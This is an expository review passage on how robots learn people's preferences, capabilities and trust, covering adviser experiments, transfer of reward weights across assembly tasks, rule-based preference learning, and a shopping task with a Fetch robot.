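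So the benefit of learning did depend on the starting estimate, mainly because that estimate had a much larger effect on the results of the advisers that could not adapt. Average trust in the non-learner was 0.73 with the informed start and 0.42 with the uniform one. Trust in the adaptive learner was only a little higher with the informed start, and players followed its advice at about 36 sites in both experiments. The comparison is rough because different people took part in each experiment, but it suggests that learning mainly protects a team against a badly chosen starting estimate.

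The default in the uniform experiment was also a poor one. Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2023) explain in *Effect of Adapting to Human Preferences on Trust in Human-Robot Teaming* that the uniform distribution also set the fixed weights of the two advisers that did not adapt. Its mean is 0.5, and under the simulation's costs an adviser with that weight has no reason of its own to recommend the vehicle unless a threat is certain. Most people put more weight on health than that. A designer who already has data on similar users would start with a better default and should expect a smaller gain from learning. Bhat and Shi acknowledge that the informed estimate fitted so well partly because the earlier players came from the same student population. An average taken from students might suit older or more varied users badly, and learning would then matter again.

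The positive result also rests on less evidence than the number of publications suggests. The 2024 book chapter reports the same 24 people and the same figures. The 2023 report covers 12 engineering students and was written while data collection was continuing, so these 12 are probably among the 24.

### More trust, same performance

People trusted the adaptive learner more but did no better with it. Bhat and colleagues point out that the drone's reading was usually enough for players to decide on their own, and players made much the same choices whichever adviser they had. On this account, they agreed more with the adaptive learner because it alone came to recommend what they were going to do anyway. That could still explain why the work felt easier, since people probably dislike overruling an adviser at twelve sites out of forty.

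With the uniform start, players' impression of their performance improved, but the measured score rose by an amount that chance could explain. The University of Michigan's press release, *Building trust between humans and robots when managing conflicting objectives*, nevertheless says that both trust and team performance improved.

The score adds the percentage of health left and the percentage of time left, weighted by the priorities the player stated on a slider before the mission. This is reasonable when there is no true reward, but it means that no player's priorities can count as wrong. The published comparisons also do not include how close the adviser's estimate came to the slider weights. Players agreed with the adviser more, but this is only indirect evidence that it learned their values.

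When a robot acts for itself, a wrong model of the person can do harm. Smith and Zhang, whose paper appears in the *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2025), had 38 people each play seven games in which they and a robot pursued a target together under risk. They encouraged caution by describing a penalty as likely and large, or boldness by describing it as unlikely and small. The robot then assumed that the person had either that attitude to risk or the opposite one. When it assumed the wrong attitude, teams earned less reward, completed fewer games and took longer, and people rated the robot as less trustworthy. The mismatch even led cautious people to take more risks. In the Michigan game, a player could overrule bad advice without penalty, which is probably why a poorly matched adviser lost trust but not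 points.

### Adopting a person's mistakes

The adaptive learner probably matched its players' choices better, but the trust ratings don't establish that it was better aligned with their values. The adviser infers weights on the assumption that people choose according to the stated odds, apart from random noise. If someone consistently misjudges the odds, the adviser will mistakenly attribute the effect on their choices to their values.

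Suppose Marta plays the game with a health weight of 0.6, so she should use the vehicle only when a threat is more than 67% likely. But a reading of 50% alarms her as much as 80% should, so she calls the vehicle at these sites. The adviser, working from the 50% reading, infers that her health weight must be above 0.67. It then starts recommending the vehicle at such sites, Marta agrees, and the team keeps spending time that she would, by her own priorities, rather save. An adviser that kept the weight at 0.6 would have told her to go in without the vehicle. That might have irritated her, but it would have given her a reason to reconsider.

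Measuring trust or agreement would not reveal this error. The performance score might, because it is based on the priorities she stated beforehand, but only if an adviser changed what she did. In the experiments, players mostly did what they would have done anyway.

In simulations by Bhat and colleagues, mismatched weights reduced trust in the adviser only when threats were common. When threats were rare, simulated players trusted an adviser even if its weights were far from their own. For example, at a site with a 10% chance of a threat, advisers with health weights of 0.5 and 0.8 both recommend going straight in, so the difference in weights doesn't change the advice.

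By contrast, extremely cautious players generally had very little trust in an adviser whose weights matched their own. The adviser bases its recommendations on the probability of a threat, but the player judges each one by what turned out to be inside the building. For a player with a health weight of 0.8, using the vehicle is the right choice when the chance of a threat is 30%, but seven out of ten such buildings contain no threat, and the wait then seems wasted. Bhat and colleagues conclude that a robot should perhaps use weights between its own and the person's, especially with very cautious people, though they have not tested this. They also point out that a person's values may not be the best ones for the team's task.

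These simulated players follow the trust rule that the adviser assumes, so advice that suits a player's weights raises trust by definition. The simulation can show what that rule implies, such as the trouble with very cautious pairs, but the evidence that adopting a player's weights raises trust comes from the experiment with the 24 students.

A robot can also gain trust in ways unrelated to sharing a person's values. In *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2018), a person and a robot clear objects off a table, and the person can step in if they doubt the robot will manage. The robot's priorities stay the same throughout. As Bhat and Shi recount, it starts with easy objects to build trust and moves on to harder ones once people are less likely to interrupt.

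A robot can seem to care about values just by following a script. In *If They Disagree, Will You Conform?*, Pusceddu, Abbo and colleagues (2025) seated 17 people in front of two robot heads that described pictures. One related each picture to human experience, saying, for instance, how good it is to have someone take care of you, while the other commented on things like the colours. Neither had learned anything about the participant. People could tell which robot was meant to be aware of values, looked at it more and saw it as more loyal. But they showed no clear preference for its opinion when they chose labels for other pictures.

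### Priorities that change during a mission

All three Michigan advisers assume that a player's weights stay the same for the whole mission. But a player with ten sites and two minutes left may well take risks they refused at the start. Bhat said in the University of Michigan release that the next step is to drop the assumption of fixed weights.

Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Learning State Dependence of Reward Weights on Trust*, used an online study on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, to learn how people's weights depend on the situation. They then ran simulations to compare a robot that uses these changing weights with one that uses constant weights. The changing weights led to more trust and better team performance, especially when a mission passed through a wider range of situations. The researchers had set the risk levels to bring out a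 difference, so the size of the gain may not carry over to ordinary missions. They describe the result as a starting point for an experiment with people, but Bhat's list of *Publications* did not include one in February 2026.

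## From one task to the next: reusing what was learned about a person's preferences

The University of Michigan's adviser learned a player's weights during a mission and used them only in that mission. A household robot would have to use what it learned while carrying soup when it next cleans a floor or packs a box. The simplest way is to keep one set of reward weights for the person and let each task supply its own features. The reward in task k is then

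$$R_k(\xi) = w \cdot \phi_k(\xi)$$

where w stays the same from task to task and φ_k measures how much of each feature an outcome of task k contains. Care means not spilling when the robot carries soup, and not leaving splinters when it clears up broken glass, but its weight is the same in both.

Suppose the robot has learned from watching Marta carry soup that she gives care a weight of 2 and speed a weight of 1. Then a glass breaks in the kitchen. The robot can vacuum the floor, which scores 0.9 for care and 0.2 for speed, or sweep it, which scores 0.4 for care and 0.9 for speed. Vacuuming totals 2 × 0.9 + 1 × 0.2 = 2.0 and sweeping totals 2 × 0.4 + 1 × 0.9 = 1.7, so the robot fetches the vacuum cleaner, even though it has never watched her clear up glass.

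However, Marta also minds noise, and each unit of it lowers an option's score by 1. Carrying soup is equally quiet on every route, so the robot could not have learned this from any number of trips. The vacuum cleaner makes 0.8 units of noise and the brush 0.1, which lowers their scores to 1.2 and 1.6. Marta would therefore prefer the brush, but the robot chooses the vacuum cleaner, even though its weights for care and speed are exactly right.

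### Predicting a long job from a short one

Showing a robot how you like a job done is tedious if the job is long. Nemlekar, Guan and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Transferring Human Preferences from Canonical to Actual Assembly Tasks*, tested whether people could show it on a short "canonical" task instead. Nineteen graduate students at the University of Southern California each did two assembly tasks. The canonical task had 6 steps, such as screwing in a bolt or threading a wire through spacers, and took just under four minutes. The other task, assembling a model aeroplane, had 17 steps and took nearly nine minutes. This first study did not use a robot. A program learned each person's weights from the canonical task and then predicted that person's next action at each step of the aeroplane assembly.

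Both tasks left people fairly free to choose the order of the steps, so the preferences here are about order. Nemlekar and colleagues described them with six features that don't mention bolts or propellers. Two record whether a step uses the same part or the same tool as the step before. The other four record whether someone does physically or mentally demanding steps early or late:

$$\phi_{\text{late}} = \psi\,\varepsilon \qquad\qquad \phi_{\text{early}} = (1-\psi)\,\varepsilon$$

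Here ε is the participant's own rating of the effort a step takes, and ψ is the fraction of the task already done. Screwing in a long bolt, if rated 6, adds 1.5 to the "late" feature a quarter of the way through the task and 4.5 three quarters of the way through. People with a high weight on this feature save hard steps for the end. Because ψ is a fraction, a weight learned on a 6-step task can also apply to a 17-step task.

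The program used maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which adjusts the weights until a simulated worker who follows them accumulates the same feature totals as the real person did. The method otherwise keeps the simulated worker's behaviour as random as possible, to avoid assuming anything the demonstration doesn't support.

The program correctly predicted 86.6% of the steps on the aeroplane, compared with 54.3% for picking at random from the available steps. A more informative baseline, which used the same six features with random weights, reached 82.8%. Most of the improvement over guessing therefore came from assuming that people care about these features at all. Learning how much each person cared about each feature added 3.8 points. This learning helped most at the first step, where three actions were available. The program predicted that step correctly for 11 of the 19 people,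 while either baseline would get it right for one in three.

In the main study in *Transfer Learning of Human Preferences for Proactive Robot Assistance in Assembly Tasks* (Nemlekar, Dhanaraj and colleagues, 2023), the program controlled a robot arm and kept learning during the aeroplane assembly. The program predicts the person's next step, and the arm reaches for the parts in advance and delivers them once the person confirms. If the person wants to do something else, the program updates its weights. It takes the steps the person has done so far, uses its current weights to predict the rest of the assembly many times, and fits new weights to these completed sequences. Fitting the weights to the first few steps alone could easily erase what the program had learned from the canonical task.

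The researchers used recorded assemblies from eighteen students to test how well different versions of the program predicted each person's steps. Accuracy was 81.8% with weights from the canonical task and updates along the way, 79.2% with random starting weights and the same updates, and 76.9% with weights from the canonical task but no updates. The first version was significantly better than each of the others, though only narrowly against the one with random starting weights (p = 0.048). A robot that starts with no information about a person and learns during the task can evidently predict about as well as one that uses weights from an earlier task and never updates them.

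Participants built the aeroplane twice, once with this robot and once with one that stayed still until they ordered a part. They spent about 174 seconds waiting for parts with the predicting robot and 184 with the other. The total time, just under ten minutes, did not differ significantly. Fourteen of the 18 participants preferred the predicting robot, but they did not trust it significantly more, perhaps because both robots always delivered the right part. Since the other robot made no predictions, the shorter wait shows the value of predicting, but it is unclear how much of the time saved came from the canonical task.

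### Choosing the first task

A canonical task is useful only if people with different preferences do it differently. In theory, a robot that could choose the tasks would need very few. Amin and colleagues describe tasks that add a known bonus or penalty for being in a particular situation. Whether the person stays or leaves shows whether their own reward for that situation outweighs the bonus or penalty. Each choice halves the range of possible rewards, so eight tasks narrow a reward between −1 and 1 to a range of less than 0.01. Amin and colleagues prove that the number of demonstrations grows only with log(1/ε), where ε is the error the robot can tolerate.

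Real assembly tasks are much less flexible, so Nemlekar, Sivagnanadasan and colleagues (2024), in *Selecting Source Tasks for Transfer Learning of Human Preferences*, looked for a way to pick the best from a large set of candidates. They call two sets of weights behaviourally equivalent in a task if they lead to the same feature totals there. Any task sorts all possible weights into classes of this kind. The first of their two measures is the information a task provides,

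$$H = -\sum_i P_i \log_2 P_i$$

where P_i is the share of possible weights in class i. A task that everyone does in the same way has a single class and provides 0 bits.

Information about the wrong thing is no help, however. Imagine that Marta may or may not mind walking on the rug, and may or may not mind noise, which makes four equally likely Martas. The next job involves a noisy trolley and no rug. A first task with a rug and no noise sorts the four into two pairs and provides 1 bit. So does a first task with noise and no rug, but only this second task tells the robot what it needs to know about the trolley. The second measure captures the difference:

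$$\text{BECS} = \frac{1}{|W|}\sum_{w \in W} \frac{|C_S(w) \cap C_T(w)|}{|C_S(w)|}$$

W is the set of possible weights, C_S(w) is the set of weights that produce the same behaviour as w in the first (source) task, and C_T(w) is the equivalent set for the later (target) task. BECS (behavioural equivalence classes similarity) is the chance that weights that fit the person's behaviour in the first task will also predict it in the later one. BECS is 1 for the noise task and 0.5 for the rug task.

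The researchers tested this measure with 19 students who did two six-step tasks and then built the model aeroplane with a robot's help. Weights from the task with a BECS of 0.47 predicted 81% of their aeroplane steps, and weights from the task with a BECS of 0.15 predicted 75%. In the lower-scoring task, all the steps that shared a tool also shared a part, so the program could not determine whether a person wanted to keep the same tool or the same part. The 2021 study had a similar problem. One participant finished the canonical task with steps that were both physically and mentally demanding. The program inferred that this person saved both kinds of step for the end, but on the aeroplane they did so only with the physically demanding ones.

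Accuracy was much lower in an online assembly game with 22 players. It was 42% after the most informative first task and 36% after the least informative one, which forced everyone into the same order. The researchers noticed that many players performed poorly by their own standards and often changed their preferences between tasks, even though each task began with a practice round in which they could work out how they liked to do it.

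All of these experiments move from one assembly task to another within a short time. Stefanos Nikolaidis, one of the researchers, said in USC Viterbi's *Robots Predict Human Intention for Faster Builds* (2023) that similar findings were likely for cooking or rearranging furniture. These experiments did not test that expectation, and "same tool" and "same part" may matter less in a living room than on a workbench.

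### Preferences as written rules

Large language models make it possible to store preferences as sentences instead of numbers. *Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making* (Hyk and Saisubramanian, 2026) does this with a system called CLIPR. It starts from about ten example requests, each with several acceptable responses, and looks for how the responses differ. It asks the user about these differences and condenses the answers into a numbered list of rules. The language model then reads the rules whenever it has to choose between actions.

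Turning a person's request into a rule can lose detail. In one published conversation, the user asks the system to avoid caffeine after 2 pm, and the resulting rule is to avoid caffeinated drinks after lunch. Rules also lack the information that weights give about how much each preference matters relative to the others. A system with the rules "serve drinks cold" and "prefer healthy options" can't decide between hot herbal tea and iced cola unless it learns which rule matters more.

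CLIPR can add that later. After each batch of decisions, it compares its accuracy on that batch with its average so far, and may ask the user for help if accuracy has dropped unusually far. If four batches scored 90%, 80%, 90% and 80% and the next scores 50%, the mean of all five is 78% and the standard deviation is about 15 points. The last batch is 28 points below the mean, which is more than the 1.5 standard deviations used as the threshold in most of the experiments, so CLIPR may ask for help. It accepts new rules only if they do at least as well as the old ones on decisions it has already processed.

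Hyk and Saisubramanian first tested CLIPR on three sets of household decisions, with a language model playing a user whose preferences they had written. CLIPR chose the preferred option 83%, 48% and 67% of the time, compared with 83%, 44% and 60% for the best alternative method on each set. Rules that one language model had written often worked for another, though how well depended on the task and the pair of models.

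They then tested CLIPR with 30 people on kitchen decisions. In 14 familiar kinds of situation, its accuracy was 84.0%, compared with 69.5% for GATE, a system that also asks questions but keeps the raw conversation instead of writing rules. Another 41 situations were new, with unfamiliar objects, different people present or a setting outside the kitchen. In these, CLIPR reached 87.3% and GATE 85.3%, a difference that was not significant. So the learned preferences did carry over to new situations, but keeping the raw conversation worked about as well as writing rules.

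The researchers also built the new situations around the same seven dimensions of preference as the earlier ones. These included hot or cold and healthy or indulgent. The test did not include a dimension that had never come up before, like Marta's dislike of noise. CLIPR also only selects actions from a list, so a robot would still have to carry them out.

Other projects start from what people do with objects. In *Pack It My Way* (2026), a robot shows where it would place something, a resident corrects it, and the robot then applies the preference after the surrounding objects have moved. Because the corrected position may no longer be available, the robot has to learn about the relation between objects, such as keeping a fragile one protected. *In-situ Value-aligned Human-Robot Interactions with Physical Constraints* (Li, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) includes adjustments that people make without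 meaning to teach the robot. These require no extra effort from the person but are probably harder to interpret.

### Keeping a preference while learning a new job

A robot that knows Marta wants mugs held near the base must also be able to hold them that way in a job it has just learned. Many robots now run on vision-language-action models, neural networks that turn camera images and an instruction into movements. To learn a new job, such a model usually needs finetuning, or further training on demonstrations of that job. Hong, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Labeled Preference Transfer for Steerable Robot Manipulation*, found that finetuning can make a robot stop responding to preferences it used to follow.

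The demonstrations may show people gripping some mugs high and others low, but they aren't labelled with the preference they show. The robot therefore learns to pick up the mug either way and to ignore the words "grasp low". Hong and colleagues solve this by having the model label the demonstrations itself. On earlier tasks, which do have labels, the model learns both to follow a preference and to recognise which preference a demonstration shows. They then freeze the recogniser, use it to label the new task's demonstrations, and finetune the robot on them.

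Several versions were compared in simulation. The two preferences were whether to place an object in the centre or the corner of a container, and how high to grip it. Each had two options, so a robot that ignored the command would still match it by chance about half the time.

| Training on the new job | Placement: preference followed | Placement: job done | Grip height: preference followed | Grip height: job done |
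|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 67% | 88% | 85% |
| Ordinary finetuning | 52% | 69% | 50% | 95% |
| Finetuning with shuffled labels | 50% | 66% | 55% | 92% |
| Finetuning with the model's own labels | 83% | 86% | 90% | 95% |
| Finetuning with correct labels | 98% | 84% | 96% | 98% |

Before finetuning, the robot followed the preference on a task it had never practised, though it often failed at the task itself. After ordinary finetuning, it followed the preference only at chance level. Finetuning with the model's own labels preserved its responsiveness, and the result for shuffled labels shows that the labels had to be correct.

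Hong and colleagues used a real robot arm to test transfer between less similar tasks. They transferred preferences about how widely to steer around an obstacle from carrying objects to pushing a bowl, and preferences for direct or bank shots from air hockey to billiards. The robot followed the command in 37 of 40 trials with their method and 21 of 40 with ordinary finetuning.

In all of these tests, someone tells the robot which option they want, using words from a fixed list. The robot does not infer Marta's preferences from living with her, so another system, perhaps one like CLIPR, would have to give it the command. The robot also needs demonstrations of the new job that show both options. In *LIBERO-PeRM*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested current models on a wider range of preferences, using a benchmark of 312 simulated tasks. The models struggled to follow preferences without training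 on them, and also had difficulty generalising learned preferences and handling conflicts between them. This benchmark also states each preference in words and does not test whether models can infer preferences from past interaction.

### When old weights mislead

The first task never revealed Marta's dislike of noise, and the 2021 study found a real case of the same problem. One participant usually did mentally demanding steps first but left a propeller hub until the end. Based on this person's comments, the researchers suspect that the participant was afraid of breaking the propellers during the remaining steps. Nothing could break in the canonical task, so the program had no feature for this concern.

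If a person does a step more than three steps earlier or later than predicted, the 2023 system shows them a list of further features and asks whether one of them matters. In the main experiment, the list had only one extra feature, the space that a part takes up, and it led only 4 of the 18 participants to depart that far from the predictions. The researchers therefore ran a follow-up with ten new people and left "keep the same part" out of the system's starting features. Accuracy was 84% when the system could ask about that feature and 71% when it could not. But the researchers had put the missing feature on the list themselves, and a robot whose list doesn't include noise cannot ask Marta about it. Making the list very long may not help either. In simulation, a program that added a feature after every wrong prediction did worse than one that waited for a large error.

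Sometimes the robot has the right feature, but how much that feature matters depends on the situation. Bhat and colleagues handled this by letting the weights change. *Context Matters* (Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu, 2025) instead keeps the weights fixed and lets the situation change the features. For example, a robot can pass close to a stove when it is off but should keep away when it is hot, even though the person values safety equally in both cases.

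Suppose speed has a weight of 1 and closeness to the stove a weight of −2. The short way scores 0.9 for speed and 0.8 for closeness, and the long way scores 0.4 and 0.1. With the stove on, the short way totals −0.7 and the long way 0.2, so the long way wins. With the stove off, a "calibrated" feature sets closeness to 0 for both, and the short way wins by 0.9 to 0.4. Without this calibration, a robot that saw Marta walk past a cold stove would infer that she doesn't mind being near it, and might assume the same when the stove is hot.

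The robot learns calibrated features by showing the person two situations and asking in which one it better respects a single feature, such as distance from the stove. The person can also answer that there is no difference. The robot can then reuse these features for any set of weights. With simulated people, it needed a tenth as many questions about overall preferences as the methods it was compared with, and with 5 to 10 such questions it was up to 15% more accurate. The robot had first asked 100 questions for each feature, though the other methods received just as many questions in total.

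Twelve people then taught the robot how the sharpness of a utensil should affect its distance from a person, and how heat should affect its distance from a stove. They rated the calibrated features as closer to their preferences than the originals, and the ratings levelled off after about 50 questions. For the distance from a person, six of them wanted roughly the same thing and the other six wanted five different variations, so a robot that started from the common pattern could still be wrong about half its users. In simulations where heat varied continuously, the method also failed on its own motivating example. It did not learn that distance is irrelevant when the stove is off, because randomly chosen questions rarely covered that case.

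A person's preferences can also change permanently. In a simulation by Nemlekar and colleagues, 20 artificial users reversed their preference weights between the canonical task and the longer one. Predictions from the old weights were 62% accurate, and updating the weights raised this to 69%. Starting from the old weights was no better than starting from random ones.

CLIPR assumes that preferences stay stable, and its safeguard against bad rules could delay a necessary change. If Marta gives up coffee, a new rule against serving it will fit last month's decisions poorly, because she still wanted coffee then, so CLIPR may reject the rule. CLIPR did recover when Hyk and Saisubramanian started it with the opposite of the user's preferences, but there the earlier decisions supported the correction.

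A change is easier to handle if the person announces it. The sandwich-making robot in *CarryOn* (2026) remembers its user's preferences between conversations, and followed revised preferences in 20 of 24 subtasks. To pass the test of correcting its memory of an object's location, it must delete the old location as well as store the new one. It needs to replace old preferences in the same way, or it will remember both that Marta drinks coffee and that she doesn't.

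More often, people start doing something differently without saying why. *Learning Task Preferences from Real-World Data* (Chen, 2023) proposes learning how someone usually prepares meals so that a robot can notice when they do it differently and may need help. If Marta stops using the big pot, she may no longer like soup, or the pot may have become too heavy for her. Updating the robot's preference weights would be right in the first case, but in the second it would record an inability as a preference and carry it into every later task.

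## Shopping with a robot: learning goals and abilities together

To tell whether Marta no longer likes soup or can no longer lift the pot, a robot has to estimate both what she wants and what she can do. *I Know What You Meant* (Jonnavittula and Losey, 2020) analyses what happens when a robot considers only what people want. In its example, someone steers a robot arm with a joystick to teach it to carry a cup of coffee. They want the cup to stay upright, but the arm is so hard to control that even their best attempt spills three quarters of the coffee. Most methods for inferring rewards assume that people can demonstrate any movement the robot can make. A robot using such a method concludes that the person wanted to spill the coffee, because the arm could have kept the cup upright.

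Jonnavittula and Losey call the movements a person is able to demonstrate their choice set. It appears in the denominator of the rule for noisily rational choice:

$$P(\xi \mid R, \Xi) = \frac{\exp(\beta R(\xi))}{\sum_{\xi' \in \Xi} \exp(\beta R(\xi'))}$$

Here Ξ is the choice set that the robot attributes to the person. Suppose the robot considers two goals equally likely, "wants the cup upright" and "wants to spill". Each quarter of the cup spilled loses a point under "upright" and earns a point under "spill", and β is 1. The person spills three quarters. If the robot assumes that they could have spilled any number of quarters from zero to four, its belief in "upright" falls from 0.5 to 0.12. If it assumes that they could only have spilled three quarters or all of it, the same demonstration raises that belief from 0.5 to 0.73.

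Jonnavittula and Losey prove that, when the person is perfectly rational, a robot that overestimates the choice set (the behaviors the person can choose from) can become certain of the wrong reward, while one that underestimates it will at worst learn nothing. Waiting for people to reveal their limits takes too long, because they are trying to do well. If someone can either tilt a cup or turn it upside down, and β, which measures how rational they are, is 5, there is at most a 29% chance that they will turn it upside down at least once in 50 demonstrations.

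Their robot therefore compares each demonstration only with similar or simpler ones, which contain small slips or use fewer or steadier joystick commands. In a test with ten students and three tasks, it estimated the intended reward more accurately than the usual method, and the students rated it higher. However, the robot assumes people have limits without finding out what they are, so it would treat an expert who tilts the cup on purpose like a beginner who cannot keep it level.

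### An unspoken shopping list

Lee, Fong and colleagues (2020), in *Getting to Know One Another*, built a robot that learns a person's limits from experience and teaches the person its own. They tested it on a shopping task in which a participant and a Fetch robot, which has one arm on a wheeled base, collect items from a table. Only the participant sees the shopping list, and she cannot tell the robot what is on it. There are eight possible lists, each with eight or nine items. The two take turns picking an item or doing nothing, and each has six turns per round.

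| Item | Participant's success rate | Robot's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow cup | 50% | 80% |
| Sweets | 100% | 0% |
| Corrosive cleaning agent | 0% | 100% |
| Green cup | 100% | 100% |

Yellow cups are uncertain because half of them are faulty, and the marks that distinguish them show up only under ultraviolet light.

One of the lists has six bottles of cleaning agent and one each of the other items. The pair can complete it only if the robot spends all six of its turns on cleaning agent while the participant collects the rest.

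A robot that ignores ability is likely to make this mistake. Suppose it considers this list and one with four yellow and five green cups equally likely, and assumes that she picks at random from the items she still needs. She takes a green cup and then a yellow one. If the robot thinks she can pick up anything, it lowers the probability of the cleaning list to 0.05, because someone who needed six bottles would probably have taken one by now. It has mistaken her inability to pick up the bottles for not wanting them. A robot that knows she can't pick them up lowers the probability only to 0.38.

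A robot that is unsure about the shopper's ability can learn about that and her shopping list at the same time. After she picks two cups, the robot lowers the probability that she has the cleaning list to 0.25 and raises the probability that she cannot pick up the bottles from, say, 0.5 to 0.60.

The same ambiguity arises between robots. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Watch, Infer, Coordinate*, point out that a robot may not take an action because it can't or because it doesn't need to. They simulated pairs of robot arms carrying a beam, where one arm had a hidden fault such as a joint with limited movement. The other arm compensated for the fault, so its movements also helped identify it. When both arms had fixed bases, using the movements of both roughly halved the error in identifying the fault.

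### Goal, ability and belief in one model

Lee and colleagues call their model the TICC-POMDP, for trust, intent, capability and calibration. Besides the contents of the shopping bag, its state includes three things that the robot cannot observe:

- the person's goal, which here is the shopping list
- the person's capabilities
- the person's belief about the robot's capabilities, such as "she thinks I can pick up the sweets"

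The goal changes every round, but the estimates of capability and belief carry over. The model resembles cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, except that Lee and colleagues plan only the robot's actions, using a model of the person.

They define capability as the probability that an action succeeds when someone attempts it. To keep this separate from everything else that affects the outcome, they split each action a into two steps:

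$$P(s' \mid s, a) = \sum_{\tilde{a}\, \in\, \{\text{success},\, \text{failure}\}} \underbrace{P(s' \mid s, \tilde{a})}_{\text{world physics}}\; \underbrace{P(\tilde{a} \mid a)}_{\text{agent capability}}$$

Suppose there are two yellow cups in the bag and someone tries to add another. According to the physics part, the bag will hold three cups if the attempt succeeds and two if it fails, whoever makes it. The capability part gives the probability of success, which is 0.8 for the robot and 0.5 for the participant. The robot can therefore keep its model of the world when it gets a new partner, and only has to learn the new partner's capabilities. For simplicity, Lee and colleagues also assume that the probability of success does not depend on the situation, so a person in their model is no more likely to drop a cup when her hands are full.

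For each action, the robot estimates a capability by dividing the number of successes by the number of attempts. With 4 successes and 1 failure, the estimated success rate is 4/5, or 0.8. If the robot then observes 3 more failures, the estimate falls to 4/8, or 0.5. The counts of successes and failures define a probability distribution over the success rate, called a Dirichlet distribution, and the estimate is its mean.

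Some of the counts represent the robot's initial assumption rather than real observations, and the larger they are, the more slowly it learns. If it had started with 40 successes and 10 failures, the same three failures would have lowered the estimate only from 0.8 to 0.75.

Lee and colleagues' robot starts by assuming that the person can do everything, which is the riskier error according to Jonnavittula and Losey. The counts also change only when someone attempts an action, and a person who knows she can't pick up the cleaning agent has no reason to try. Lee and colleagues therefore let both partners fail on purpose. With one gesture, the participant can signal to the robot that she wants a bottle but can't take it. In *MindHelper* (2026), a benchmark for assistive robots, the robot similarly has to infer what someone wants from behaviour such as repeated failed attempts. Some of the people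 in its scenarios are children or wheelchair users.

The robot cannot solve the problem exactly because there are too many possible bag contents, more than 10^10 in the largest simulated version. Instead, it simulates thousands of possible continuations before each turn. Each simulation starts with a guess drawn from the robot's current belief, such as "she needs cleaning agent and can't pick it up", then plays out the robot's actions, the person's responses and whether each attempt succeeds. The simulated person tends to choose actions that worked well for the same list in earlier simulations. The robot takes the action with the best average result, observes what the real person does, and runs new simulations for the next turn.

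### Showing the person what the robot cannot do

The person's belief about the robot can be wrong too. If she thinks the robot can pick up sweets, she may leave them for it. Lee and colleagues therefore give the robot an extra reward at every step, based on how closely her believed success rate p matches the true rate q:

$$\text{overlap} = \min(p, q) + \min(1-p,\, 1-q) = 1 - |p - q|$$

The robot cannot observe her belief, so it estimates p by assuming that she counts successes and failures as it does. If her counts for sweets are 4 successes and 1 failure, p is 0.8. The true rate is 0, so the overlap is 0.2. After she sees three more failures, p is 0.5 and the overlap rises to 0.5. Each new failure raises the overlap by less than the one before. The first adds 0.13 and the third adds 0.07, and it would take 15 new failures to raise the overlap from 0.2 to 0.8.

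Every demonstration of a failure uses up one of the robot's turns. With the six-bottle list, a single demonstration would rule out completing it in that round. The benefit comes later, when the person knows that she has to take the sweets herself. Lee and colleagues reward better calibration immediately to encourage the robot to give up a turn for the sake of later rounds.

A robot that really dropped things to make this point would be a nuisance, so it needs a gesture instead. Kwon, Huang and Dragan (2018), in *Expressing Robot Incapability*, designed gestures for robots whose hand cannot complete a movement, for instance because a cup is too heavy to lift. The hand stays on the cup while the rest of the robot acts out the lift. Their program looks for a motion ξ that minimises

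$$\sum_{b} d(\Delta_b, \Delta_{\text{hand}}) + \frac{1}{\lambda}\sum_t \lVert \xi_{t+1} - \xi_t \rVert^2$$

Δ_b is the distance and direction that body part b moves, where b is the elbow, shoulder or base. Δ_hand is the movement the hand would have made if it could, and d measures how poorly the two match. The other term keeps the motion smooth, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. With a heavy cup, the robot raises its elbow. Kwon and colleagues also tried copying the joint angles of a successful lift, but this lowered the elbow.

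In a study, 120 people watched online videos of a simulated robot failing at one of five tasks, such as lifting a cup or opening a locked cabinet. Half saw the new gestures and half saw the robot repeat the failed action. With the gestures, 95% picked the correct goal from four options, compared with 60% without them. The gestures also helped people identify why the robot had failed and made them more willing to help and work with it.

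However, these gestures cover only cases where the hand cannot move as intended. Kwon and colleagues state that their method does not apply to grasping failures. The sweets were too small for the Fetch robot to pick up, so it hovered above them, and Kwon and colleagues' results don't show whether people understand hovering. Their method is also not meant to distinguish a cup that is too heavy from a robot that is too weak. This could matter later, since someone who blames the cup may well ask the robot to lift another cup.

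The robot can also show what it can do before the work starts, without using any turns. In *Show Me What You Can Do*, Gao, Yuan and colleagues (2021) had a robot demonstrate how far its arm could reach. The robot estimated which places the viewer thought it could reach, and favoured movements through places the viewer wrongly thought were out of range. After a few demonstrations, participants judged its reach more accurately and then cleared a table with it more efficiently.

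A robot that can talk can tell people what it is able to do. In *What Can You Say to a Robot?*, Reimann, Hindriks and colleagues (2025) had 120 people talk to a robot in a restaurant setting. People preferred a robot that explained its abilities in advance, and they spoke to it more naturally.

### Five rounds with the Fetch robot

Lee and colleagues first compared their robot in simulation with a standard one, which inferred the shopping list but had no model of capability and no reward for calibration. Both had five rounds to learn, and the researchers measured their rewards over the next five. The new robot earned more on average, whether there were few or many items, lists or simulated continuations. But knowing who can do what was especially valuable in the versions with five kinds of item, because for each item one partner could always pick it up and the other succeeded at most one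 time in ten.

They then recruited 28 people from a university community and randomly assigned 14 to each robot. After a practice round in which a human demonstrator took the robot's place, each participant played five rounds with different lists. Everyone got the lists in the same order.

Participants earned higher average rewards with the new robot over the last three rounds, after it had time to learn (t(22) = 3.47, p = 0.002). Rewards were higher in each of these rounds, but the difference was significant only in round 4 (p = 0.009), not in round 3 (p = 0.12) or round 5 (p = 0.10). The average is a better test because single rounds are noisy with so few participants.

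After the final round, participants also reported more trust in the new robot (p = 0.037). This evidence is weaker because trust was one of four survey questions, and the difference would not be significant after a standard correction for four comparisons. The groups did not differ significantly on the other three questions, which asked whether the robot trusted the participant, understood what they were capable of, and could infer their intentions. So the new robot improved the team's results, but participants did not clearly feel that it understood them better.

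These results exclude four participants who said after the last round that the robot was worse than they were at picking up the bottle, even though they could not pick it up at all themselves. Lee and colleagues treated this answer as a failed consistency check. The four may not have been paying attention, but they may instead have held the kind of false belief that the robot was supposed to correct.

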